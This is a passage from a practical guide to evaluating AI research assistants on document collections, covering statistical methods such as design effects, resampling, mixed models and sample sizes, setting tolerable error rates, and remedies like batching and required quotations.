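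The tester scores only the infection figures, because a broad question would otherwise give the model more chances to make a mistake. We assume that the model never declines to answer, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the number out of 180 in brackets.

| Version | 10 documents | 100 documents | 300 documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% (18) | 15% (27) | 20% (36) | 15% |
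| Broad | 10% (18) | 20% (36) | 35% (63) | 21.7% |
| Incomplete | 30% (54) | 35% (63) | 40% (72) | 35% |
| Average | 16.7% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 23.9% |

### Main effects and interactions

The averages give the main effects. Leaving out information raises the error rate by 20 percentage points (from 15% to 35%), broadening the question raises it by 6.7 points, and going from 10 to 300 documents raises it by 15 points.

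But the average for broad questions hides a pattern. Broad and complete questions do equally well with 10 documents, while with 300 the broad ones do 15 points worse. When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction, and they measure it as a difference of differences:

Broad questions: (35 − 20) − (10 − 10) = 15 points

Incomplete questions: (40 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 0 points

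In this invented case, a user with ten documents can ask broad questions without extra errors, but should split up such questions for a collection of 300. Filling in missing details helps by the same amount at every collection size.

An interaction between two factors can reverse a result. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's developer interface, with web search on and off. With search off, the website was less accurate than the developer interface on both question collections, but with search on it was more accurate on one of them. Someone who tested only with search off could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the website performs with search on.

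### Why repeats are not independent

A cell contains 180 answers but only 60 questions, and a question that defeats the model once will often defeat it again. The 36 errors on complete questions with 300 documents are spread like this:

| Wrong answers out of three | Questions | Questions expected if repeats were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 31 |
| 1 | 7 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | Fewer than 1 |

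The tester can estimate the correlation between repeats from how often they disagree. Three repeats of a question form three pairs, so 60 questions give 180 pairs. Each of the 11 questions with mixed results has two pairs that disagree, which makes 22 pairs, or 12%. Independent answers with a 20% error rate would disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. The correlation is therefore about 1 − 0.12/0.32, or 0.6.

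The design effect shows how much information the correlation costs. With *k* repeats and a correlation of ρ:

Design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ = 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2

The 180 answers provide as much information about the error rate as about 82 (180/2.2) independent answers would. The 95% interval around the 20% error rate therefore widens from 15–26% to 13–30%.

More repeats would not help much. With a correlation of 0.6, even unlimited repeats of 60 questions would be equivalent to only 60/0.6 = 100 independent answers, whereas 180 different questions asked once would give 180. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also recommends more questions with fewer repeats when the budget is limited. It describes two cases in which an agent is right 73% of the time, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. Repeats add more information when the model is less consistent, so asking 60 questions three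 times each would be equivalent to about 78 independent answers in the first case and 113 in the second.

Questions can be related too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how this affects results on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to be from the true value, was 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages and 0.44 when he ignored them. If ten of the hospital questions concern the same inspection report, the tester should treat them as one group in every calculation below.

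### Right once and right every time

The same table shows that 80% of the individual answers were right, but only 42 of the 60 questions (70%) got three right answers. A user who asks once and checks the answer needs the first figure, but someone who runs the same question every month without checking needs to know how often the model is right every time.

The two figures can be far apart even for the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Under the strictest scoring, a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each task (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest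 Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try but passed an average of only 85.8% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, with 97.8% of its answers correct and 92.4% of the families passed. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. If it had always got a family either entirely right or entirely wrong, it would have passed 97.8%. The actual 92.4% is between the two, so its errors were concentrated in certain families but not confined to them. Testing only one version of each task once would have missed many of these weak spots.

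The rates don't apply to documents. More than half of the tasks include a picture, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading one. Kelly and colleagues also kept only original tasks that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters made mistakes too, getting 90.8% of the original tasks right on one attempt.

A tester can use the design by replacing some repeats with close variants, such as the same question with its words reordered or with 2021 in place of 2019. In the study by Encarnación and colleagues, even exact repeats gave inconsistent answers for up to 21% of the questions, depending on the condition.

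### Resampling whole questions

The design effect works for the error rate in one cell. To estimate a difference between cells, the tester can use the fact that every cell has the same 60 questions. Here are four of the questions, with the number of wrong answers out of three.

| Question | Complete, 10 documents | Broad, 10 documents | Complete, 300 documents | Broad, 300 documents | Difference of differences |
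|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100 points |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −67 points |

Question C is simply hard, and because it is equally hard everywhere, it adds nothing to the interaction.

The interaction is the average of the last column over all 60 questions. To find its 95% interval, the tester can resample:

1. Draw 60 questions at random from the 60, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
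2. Take all the answers to each question drawn, and count them twice if the question came up twice.
3. Calculate the difference of differences for this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250.

Drawing single answers instead of whole families would treat the repeats as independent. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Kelly and colleagues also drew whole families.

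In the invented data, the last column has a standard deviation of 49 points. The standard error is therefore 49/√60, or 6.3 points, and the interval for broad questions runs from about 3 to 27 points. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average like this one, because the formula gives nearly the same interval. Resampling is more useful for selective risk, where the number of attempted answers varies.

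If the column for incomplete questions varies as much, its interval runs from −12 to 12 points. The estimate of zero therefore does not rule out an interaction large enough to matter.

Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of documents. Shuffling the documents differently for each repeat tests more collections without adding runs, but the tester then can't tell whether an answer changed because of the documents or by chance.

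### One model for all the answers

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the main effects and the interaction together. For complete and broad questions with 10 and 300 documents, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bB* + *cD* + *dBD* + *u*<sub>*q*</sub>

Here *p* is the chance of a wrong answer, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. *B* is 1 for a broad question and 0 for a complete one, and *D* is 1 for 300 documents and 0 for 10. The effect of breadth with 10 documents is *b*, the effect of the larger collection on complete questions is *c*, and the interaction between the two is *d*. To allow for the repeats, every question also has its own number, *u*<sub>*q*</sub>, which raises or lowers the odds of a wrong answer by the same factor in all the cells. The incomplete version and the set of 100 documents add more terms of the same kind.

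The statistical model measures effects in odds, so it can show a different interaction from the one in percentage points. Suppose leaving information out of the question raises the error rate from 10% to 30% with 10 documents and from 20% to 40% with 300. The increase is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the odds of an error are multiplied by 3.9 with 10 documents and by 2.7 with 300. The model would therefore show an interaction even though there is none in percentage points. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many wrong answers to expect.

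Odds ratios from these models also tend to look large. Sadi and colleagues compared complete questions with versions that lacked their subject. They found that the missing subject multiplied the odds of an error by 4.12 in a mixed-effects model, but by only 1.69 when they calculated the odds from the overall error rates. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the questions varied greatly in difficulty. Quadrupling the odds raises an error rate of 50% to 80%, but it raises a rate of 1% only to about 4%, and a rate of 99% by less than one percentage point. The overall error rate therefore rises much less than the odds ratio for a single question suggests.

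In the formula above, *u*<sub>*q*</sub> accounts only for differences in difficulty between questions. If broadening also harms the answers to some questions more than others, the model should include a further term for that, or it will understate the uncertainty in the effect of breadth. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that conclusions can depend on specifying this part of the model correctly, and its own first attempt is an example. A simple check is to compare the model's results with those from resampling.

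### Counting the answers that changed

When a model answers each question once in each of two conditions, and each answer is marked right or wrong, McNemar's test is a shortcut for comparing the conditions. It uses only the pairs of answers in which the result changed. If the condition makes no difference, a change from right to wrong should be as likely as one from wrong to right.

In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, five models answered both versions of a question in 469 cases. In 97 of them, the answer was right for the complete question and wrong for the incomplete one. In 20 it was the other way round, and in the remaining 352 nothing changed. With *b* = 97 and *c* = 20, the test statistic is:

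χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 76² / 117 = 49.4

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5%. For 49.4, the p-value is about 2 in a trillion.

That p-value is too small, because the five models answered the same questions and may have failed on the same ones. In the worst case, all five always change together, and the design effect is 5. Dividing the test statistic of 49.4 by 5 gives 9.9 and a p-value of about 0.2%, so the finding remains statistically significant even then.

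The test leaves out every pair in which the model asked for clarification or declined, so the tester still has to report coverage separately.

In the hospital test, the three repeats of each question first have to be combined into one result, for example by taking the majority. Suppose that with 300 documents, 14 questions are right in the complete version and wrong in the incomplete one, and 2 go the other way. When fewer than 25 questions change, the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to an exact calculation. Here, it gives a 0.4% chance that 16 coin tosses would split 14 to 2 or more unevenly.

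### How many questions an interaction needs

The tester should choose the number of questions before the test, based on the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Miller gives a formula for this. With the usual settings, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it becomes:

Number of questions = 7.85 × *V* / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference of interest, and *V* is the variance across questions of the quantity the tester calculates for each question, such as the difference of differences.

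An interaction has a larger *V* because it combines more noise. Suppose that, after we remove each question's general difficulty, its error rate still varies independently in each cell with a variance of 0.06. A difference between two cells contains the noise of both, so its *V* is 0.12. The interaction combines four cells, so its *V* is 0.24. The main effect averages three two-cell differences, one for each level of the other factor, and this cancels some of the noise and reduces *V* to 0.04.

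| What the tester wants to detect | *V* | Questions for 10 points | Questions for 5 points | Smallest effect that 60 questions can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0.04 | 32 | 126 | 7 points |
| Difference between two cells | 0.12 | 95 | 377 | 13 points |
| Interaction | 0.24 | 189 | 754 | 18 points |

Detecting an interaction takes six times as many questions as detecting a main effect of the same size. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, and detecting one half the size of the main effect takes 24 times as many questions. The invented test detected its 15-point interaction, but a test with 60 questions would detect one of that size only about two times in three.

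The ratio will often be less extreme with real questions. If missing information harms the answers to some questions more than others at every collection size, measuring the main effect will take more questions than the table shows.

Halving the effect you want to detect quadruples the amount of data you need. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 tasks. Detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36.

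A tester limited to 1,620 answers can detect a smaller interaction by using more questions and giving up repeats. With a single answer to each question in each cell, the variance would rise from 0.06 to about 0.10, because about 0.02 of the 0.06 comes from chance differences between repeats. Even so, 180 questions asked once in every cell would detect an interaction of 13 points instead of 18. The tester would have to write 120 more questions and their answers, and would no longer learn how consistent the model is. A compromise is to repeat only a random third of the questions.

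A sample size calculation applies only to the comparison it was made for. Encarnación and colleagues planned for at least 197 questions in each collection to detect a small difference in accuracy, roughly that between 20% and 28.5%. That is enough to compare one rate with a fixed value, but comparing two separate groups would require 393 questions in each. Asking the same questions in every condition makes up for some of the shortfall, but the researchers describe 197 as a minimum that does not guarantee enough data for every comparison.

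The variance is the hardest number to guess in advance, but a pilot with 15 or 20 questions in the four cells that matter most gives a rough estimate. The pilot questions can stay in the final test if the tester changes nothing after seeing the pilot results.

### When the model makes no errors

Some errors, such as invented quotations, may not occur in the test at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 300 answers without an error, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%, or one invented quotation in every hundred answers. (The upper end of the usual 95% interval is slightly higher, about 1.3%, because it leaves only 2.5% at that end.)

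Repeats weaken this conclusion as well. If the 300 answers are three repeats of 100 questions with a correlation of 0.6, they carry as much information as 136 independent answers, and the limit rises to 2.2%. But the tester can't estimate the correlation from answers that contain no errors, so it is safer to count only the 100 questions, which gives a limit of 3%. For one cell of the hospital test, with 60 questions, the limit is 5%. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 different questions with no errors.

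### Correcting for many comparisons

Nine cells form 36 pairs. If no two cells differed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would be 84%. The best protection against false positives is to write down a few comparisons before the test and correct for all of them.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six comparisons, it multiplies the smallest by 6, the next by 5, and so on, and never lets a corrected value be smaller than the one before it. In the invented test, with the variances given above, the results are:

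| Planned comparison | Difference | p-value | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete and complete questions | 20 points | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 300 and 10 documents | 15 points | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Broad and complete questions | 6.7 points | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 100 and 10 documents | 6.7 points | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Interaction, broad questions and 300 documents | 15 points | 1.8% | 3.9% |
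| Interaction, incomplete questions and 300 documents | 0 points | 100% | 100% |

The p-values for five of the six differences stay below 5%. Comparing all 36 pairs of cells instead would require a much larger correction. For example, the results for complete questions with 10 and with 300 documents differ by 10 points, with a p-value of 2.5%. Holm's correction for 36 comparisons raises this to 46%.

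The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and would give 3.6% for the same pair. Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of findings that are false. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate further. Holm's method is better if one comparison will decide whether an organisation uses the model.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to include the comparisons that the tester made but did not report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were no longer significant, though each would have been significant if tested alone. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't pair the models' answers by question. Pairing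 them might have confirmed more of the gaps.

### Temperature and model versions

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between repeats, unless the model will run at that temperature in use. Suppose that at the normal temperature, the model is right 60% of the time on one true-or-false question and 40% of the time on another. At zero, it always picks the more likely answer, so it is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second. The variation between repeats disappears, but the variation between questions grows, and repeating can't reduce it. In Miller's example with questions of every difficulty, a temperature of zero triples the lowest variance that repeating can achieve.

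The temperature setting can also change the error rate. In Roig's larger study, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but higher temperatures reduced fabrication for most models. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical results. At that setting, Qwen3-235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. The tester should therefore use the temperature that users will have. Chat products usually don't show the temperature, so the tester has to use them as they are.

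The software that runs the model can also affect the results. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated in 14.4% of cases on one type of server and in 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that the two ran different versions of the program that serves the model.

Companies can change a model or its instructions during a test without telling users. If the tester runs all the complete questions on Monday and all the incomplete ones on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of missing information. Running the 1,620 requests in random order spreads any such change across all nine cells. Encarnación and colleagues collected all their answers within a week for a similar reason.

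If a product offers dated model versions, the tester should use one of them, because a name such as "latest" may refer to a different model a month later. Asking the same ten questions at the beginning and end of the test can also help show whether the answers have changed. Ten questions will reveal only a large change, but that would be a reason to start the test again.

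## Deciding which research tasks the model can be trusted with

A finished test gives a rate for each kind of error in every cell. To decide what the model may do, the user first picks the cells that resemble the planned work. Someone who will look up infection counts in a dozen inspection reports needs the result for complete, narrow questions with 10 documents, and can ignore the results for broad questions over 300. If the real collection falls between two tested sizes, it is usually safer to use the result for the larger size.

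### A tolerable rate for each kind of error

How many errors the user can accept depends on the damage an error does and on how often a reader catches it first. Suppose the model saves 40 minutes per question, after the time spent checking its answer. The user is willing to lose up to 30 of those minutes to errors on average, and allows 6 minutes for each of five kinds. The limit for each kind is then:

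Highest tolerable rate = allowed loss per question / (loss × chance that the loss occurs)

The chance that an error causes a loss is the chance that the reader misses it. When the model refuses, the user always loses the 40 minutes they hoped to save. The figures are invented and leave out the few minutes needed to correct an error the reader catches.

| Error | Loss | Chance that the loss occurs | Highest tolerable rate |
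|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 10 hours | 20% | 5% |
| Fabricated quotation | 50 hours | 10% | 2% |
| Unsupported interpretation | 5 hours | 50% | 4% |
| Omission | 5 hours | 80% | 2.5% |
| Refusal of an answerable question | 40 minutes | 100% | 15% |

An omission does a tenth of the damage of a fabricated quotation, but readers rarely notice what an answer leaves out, so the highest acceptable rates for the two errors are nearly the same. The tester can estimate how often readers miss each kind of error by planting examples in sound answers and counting how many a colleague finds.

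Some errors, such as a false accusation in print or a wrong dose, cause damage that can't be measured in hours. A person has to check every claim that could cause such damage, comparing it with the source, however low the model's error rate is.

### A model that passes on average and fails at one task

In this invented test, the model answered 300 different questions in each of four cells. The limit for wrong values is 5%.

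| Task and document set | Answers with a wrong value | Rate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure, 10 documents | 4 | 1.3% | 0.5–3.4% | Permit |
| Look up a figure, 300 documents | 9 | 3% | 1.6–5.6% | Test more questions |
| Combine several documents, 10 documents | 6 | 2% | 0.9–4.3% | Permit |
| Combine several documents, 300 documents | 36 | 12% | 8.8–16.2% | Refuse |

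Wrong values occur at a rate of 12% in the last task and take up 14 minutes per question, more than twice the allowance. A user who looked only at the average rate, 4.6%, would let the model do all four tasks. The second task is undecided because its interval includes the limit.

The written permission should cover only what the test supports. Here it might read: "The model may look up and combine figures in up to 10 inspection reports, when the question names the hospital and years, using this version of the product. A person opens the cited page for every figure." A task must also pass the same check for each of the other kinds of error.

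### A model that rarely fabricates but often refuses

A second hypothetical model makes up a figure in only one of 100 probes that ask for a fact missing from the documents, but it declines to answer 120 of 300 questions that the documents do answer. That 40% rate is above the 15% limit.

This failure is less serious than the first one because everybody can see a refusal. Refusals add 16 minutes per question on average. If the other errors add 3 minutes, the model still saves 21 of the 40 minutes, which could be acceptable to a user willing to answer the refused questions by hand. The model would be a bad choice for counting how many hospitals had more than 40 infections, since the total would leave out every hospital it refused to report on.

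When the model refuses to answer, the tester should check whether the evidence reached it before changing anything. The search is at fault if the evidence didn't arrive; otherwise, the model may be too cautious. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial retrieval products and found that 11% of the refusals by one of them, CustomGPT.ai, came with citations, a sign that it had usable evidence. The study attributes most of the risk of hallucination to each product's policy on when to answer. When the documents lacked the answer, systems still answered between 0% and 98% of the questions.

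The tester can try instructing the model to answer whenever a passage states the answer, and to mark any doubt. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) gives some support for this. Restricting models to the retrieved evidence made their answers worse than no retrieval in 30% of cases. But those questions concerned medicine and Wikipedia topics, which a model can partly answer from memory, and a model should not answer questions about private inspection reports that way. A looser instruction will probably lead to more fabrication, so the tester needs to rerun the absent-fact probes as well as the questions the model refused.

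### Changes to try after other failures

The labels suggest where to start.

| What went wrong | Change to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers about the wrong subject | Complete the question, or let the model ask | The user's time, and longer runs |
| Answers that follow an outdated or repeated document | Remove copies and mark which version counts | Sorting the files by hand |
| Omissions and wrong totals in large collections | Process the documents in batches | More requests, and errors in merging |
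| Wrong answers although the search found the evidence | Retrieve fewer passages | More searches that miss the evidence |
| Claims that readers can't trace | Require a quotation for each claim | Longer answers and more checking |

After any change, the tester must rerun every cell the permission will cover, including those that already passed, because a change that helps one task can harm another. The rerun must use new questions, because a tester who tries six changes on the same questions and keeps the one that scores best will be selecting partly for luck.

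#### Completing the question

Leaving out scope and technical terms did the most consistent harm in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and adding them takes only a few words. If users don't know what is missing, the model can ask, though most agents rarely do so unprompted.

Letting the model ask clarifying questions can be expensive. In the test by Feng and colleagues, it raised the cost of a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $0.99 to $2.22 and brought the report 5 points closer to the target on a 100-point scale. For GPT-5.1, the cost rose from $0.47 to $0.59, for a gain of 3.4 points. Luo and colleagues found that clarifying questions improved reports even when the original request was fairly complete, but concluded that in those cases the agent's searching and reasoning mattered more than the extra detail.

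Asking the model to state its assumptions takes less effort, but there is no good evidence that it improves the answers. It may still reduce the harm from wrong assumptions, because a user who sees "I have assumed that you mean St Anne's" at the top of an answer is much more likely to catch the mistake. The user can then tolerate a higher rate of such errors.

#### Removing copies and settling conflicts

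The effect of duplicates depends on whether the documents agree. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. The models thus treated repetition as independent support. When distinct documents did change an answer, however, fewer were needed than with paraphrases.

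*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested models on questions about fictional events, using only documents that supported the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 87.8% with five separately written documents. Three other small models showed the same pattern.

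Removing copies matters mainly when the documents disagree, as when six news sites reprint a wrong figure from a draft. Independent reports of the same fact are worth keeping, even if they look redundant.

Software can't yet reliably settle the conflicts on its own. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that estimates how strongly each passage supports each claim. The system raised the share of conflicts resolved from 35% to 51% on a set of ambiguous questions, which leaves about half unresolved. A person who knows the documents should mark superseded versions before the model reads them.

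#### Working in batches

When documents are processed in batches, the model answers the question for a few documents at a time, and a final step merges the partial answers. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three possible sources of error: the question may depend on links between batches, the model may misread a batch, and the merging step may combine sound results badly. Shorter batches reduce misreading but not the other two errors.

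The paper's example is a search for the second-smallest number in a long list that has been split into batches. If the model returns only the second-smallest number from each batch, the merged answer can be wrong even when every batch's result is correct. It has to return the two smallest numbers from each batch. In the paper's experiments with models from 2024, a weaker model working in batches could beat GPT-4o reading everything at once, provided the text was long enough and the batches could be handled separately.

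Later results are less favourable. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) assigned one agent to each document and had another model merge the findings. They used 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text per question.

| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All documents read at once | 68.0 |
| One agent per document | 58.1 |
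| Ordinary retrieval | 33.0 |

Using one agent per document cost 38% as much as reading everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to batches, because a cheaper model read only retrieved passages of each document. But *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) also found no benefit from batches. It split documents of 100 pages or more into batches of page images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.193, compared with 0.204 when it received each document in one request.

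Batches are therefore worth trying when the collection doesn't fit in the context window or when the current tool uses retrieval. They suit questions that can be asked of each document separately. To count the hospitals with more than 40 infections, the user can ask the model for one figure per report and do the count in a spreadsheet, so the model doesn't have to merge the results. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation mistakes through multi-agent systems and found that agents summarising a single document made the fewest. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem at the top level was incorrect citations by the coordinating agent.

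#### Retrieving fewer passages

The best number of passages can be very small. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), a retrieval system did best with three passages on questions about materials and five on questions about vaccine adjuvants, and its performance declined with more. *Facet-Level Tracing* found that cases where models ignored evidence they had received were four to seven times as common as cases where the search failed to supply it. Both results are reasons not to raise the number of passages as a first response to errors.

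One way to find the evidence without adding too much competing text is to start with a few passages and read more only when needed. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, that searches thousands of pages of regulatory filings. An early version passed 15,000 to 25,000 tokens to the model at once. In the later version, an agent typically receives five passages per search and opens a whole document only if the expected gain in evidence justifies the delay and expense. This approach is slower, typically taking 10 to 20 minutes for complex questions and sometimes an hour.

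#### Requiring quotations

Hagar and colleagues advise newsrooms to make models attach a passage marker to every claim if the tool doesn't already cite its sources. Recent models can follow a stricter version of this rule. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations and checked the quotations against the source. A matching quotation accompanied 34% of claims from GPT-4.1 mini and 50% from Claude Haiku 4.5, but at least 94% from each of the other seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4.

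A real quotation may still fail to support the claim next to it, and a citation does not show what led to the answer. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its decision most, and checked its responses by removing the documents one at a time. The model was right for only 26% of the questions.

The timing of citations also affects their accuracy and coverage. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations to a finished text. On one set of factual claims, citations added during writing were 94% correct but covered only 27% of what needed a citation. Those added afterwards were 75% correct and covered 74%. A user who opens every citation may prefer the second method, because it leaves them fewer sources to find themselves.

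### Research agents that choose their own searches

With a research agent, the tester no longer decides how many documents the model reads. The agent might open 5 pages for one question and 80 for the next. Because harder questions lead to longer searches, comparing the error rates of short and long runs would not isolate the effect of document count.

Instead of supplying document sets, the tester can run the same questions with limits of 10, 50 and 150 tool calls, where each search or page opened counts as one call. For each run, the tester should also record the documents opened, the total tokens and how the run ended.

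*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found that how a search agent's run ends matters. The researchers tested four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three collections of difficult search questions. Each run lasted up to 100 turns, and they repeated most experiments five times. Another model sorted the endings into confident answers, uncertain answers, giving up, and no answer because the agent reached a limit. Its labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of 300 cases.

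As the searches grew longer, accuracy fell sharply. Most early errors were confident wrong answers. Later, the agents more often gave up or gave a wrong answer with low confidence, long before the context window was full. This also happened on questions that the same model usually solved. Telling the agent to continue had almost no effect. GLM-4.7's rate of these inconclusive failures on BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

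Xia and colleagues then tested seven ways of shortening the context during a search. Some summarise earlier steps, some delete old search results, and one hands subtasks to other agents that return only a summary. All seven raised average accuracy for both models in the main comparison. The table shows results for a method that keeps the latest three turns in full, deletes older search results, and summarises the search when it gets too long. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, so it is the closest of the three to a user's own files.

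| Model and collection | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and uncertain | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp | 35% → 48% | 53% → 16% | 0% → 18% | 22 → 47 |
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp-Plus | 72% → 79% | 24% → 18% | 3% → 1% | 15 → 30 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 34% → 45% | 58% → 31% | 0% → 13% | 28 → 50 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-Plus | 66% → 79% | 26% → 19% | 8% → 0% | 16 → 29 |

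The gains came with about twice as many tool calls. On BrowseComp, much of the fall in inconclusive failures came from agents that kept searching until they ran out of turns. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of a shorter context from the benefit of searching longer.

Another remedy was to run each question eight times, discard the runs in which the model ended up doubtful or gave up, and choose among the rest. Discarding those runs raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points compared with choosing among all eight. Users of commercial products may be unable to do this, because the doubt often appears only in the model's reasoning, while the answer sounds as confident as any other. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because their makers usually hide the reasoning.

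Long searches can also make citations less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) limited two agents to between 2 and 150 tool calls and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

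At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed a problem. The exact rates are uncertain because the figures for two calls could be based on as few as 14 and 5 citations. Longer reports may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

More searching can sometimes help. *W&D* (2026) found that agents answered more accurately when they ran several searches at once, and its manual review of the runs suggests that comparing sources helped. Asked about the share of women in North African parliaments, an agent with parallel searches compared several sources and chose an official United Nations report, while one that searched step by step relied on an unofficial database and answered incorrectly. Permission to use an agent should therefore state the tool-call limit under which the agent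 passed testing. If the product offers no such limit, the tester can only test the agent as supplied and apply the permission to questions similar to those tested.

### Whether a test predicts real work

Passing an artificial test may be weak evidence that a model can do real research. Results can differ even between similar tests. For example, handing subtasks to other agents raised GLM-4.7's accuracy by 10 points on one of Xia and colleagues' collections of web questions and by 1 point on another. Real questions and files are also messier than those in most tests.

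The tester should check the prediction before relying on it. The tester can take unpublished projects that colleagues have already finished, give the model the original documents and questions, and label its answers as in the test. Suppose the predicted rate of answers with wrong values is 5%, but 9 of 60 answers about the finished projects contain one. If the prediction were right, nine or more such answers would occur about 0.3% of the time. The user should then withdraw the permission and find out how the real questions differ from the test.

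A close match on 60 answers is only moderate evidence that the model can be trusted with a task, and it doesn't show how well the model will do on the next topic. For a new kind of document, staff should also do the first few dozen tasks by hand and compare their answers with the model's.

### Retesting after an update

Results also go out of date, and a newer model isn't always better. In the main comparison by Onweller and colleagues, which had no fixed series of search limits, the share of supported claims fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. It rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6.

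Repeating the full test after every update would take too long. A small regression set, which is a fixed group of questions for detecting deterioration, can show when the full test is needed. It might contain:

- 60 questions from the permitted tasks, asked over the largest permitted collection
- 20 absent-fact probes, each paired with an answerable question of the same form
- 10 questions with a known trap, such as a superseded draft or a hospital with a similar name

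If the model normally gets 2% of questions wrong, the tester can set the alarm at four errors in the 60 questions. A false alarm then occurs about 3% of the time. The test has an 86% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 10%, but it will miss a rise to 5% in about two cases out of three. The tester can therefore use it to withdraw a product that has become much worse, but not to renew a permission whose error limit is close to the measured rate.

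The tester should run the question set after every announced update and also once a month, since some changes are not announced. The tester should also keep the questions and answers off the public web, because a later model might be trained on them.

### What people still have to check

The limits in the first table assume that someone reads the answers carefully. If readers grow used to good answers and start to miss 80% of wrong values instead of 20%, the tolerable error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%, and a model that had passed comfortably may fail.

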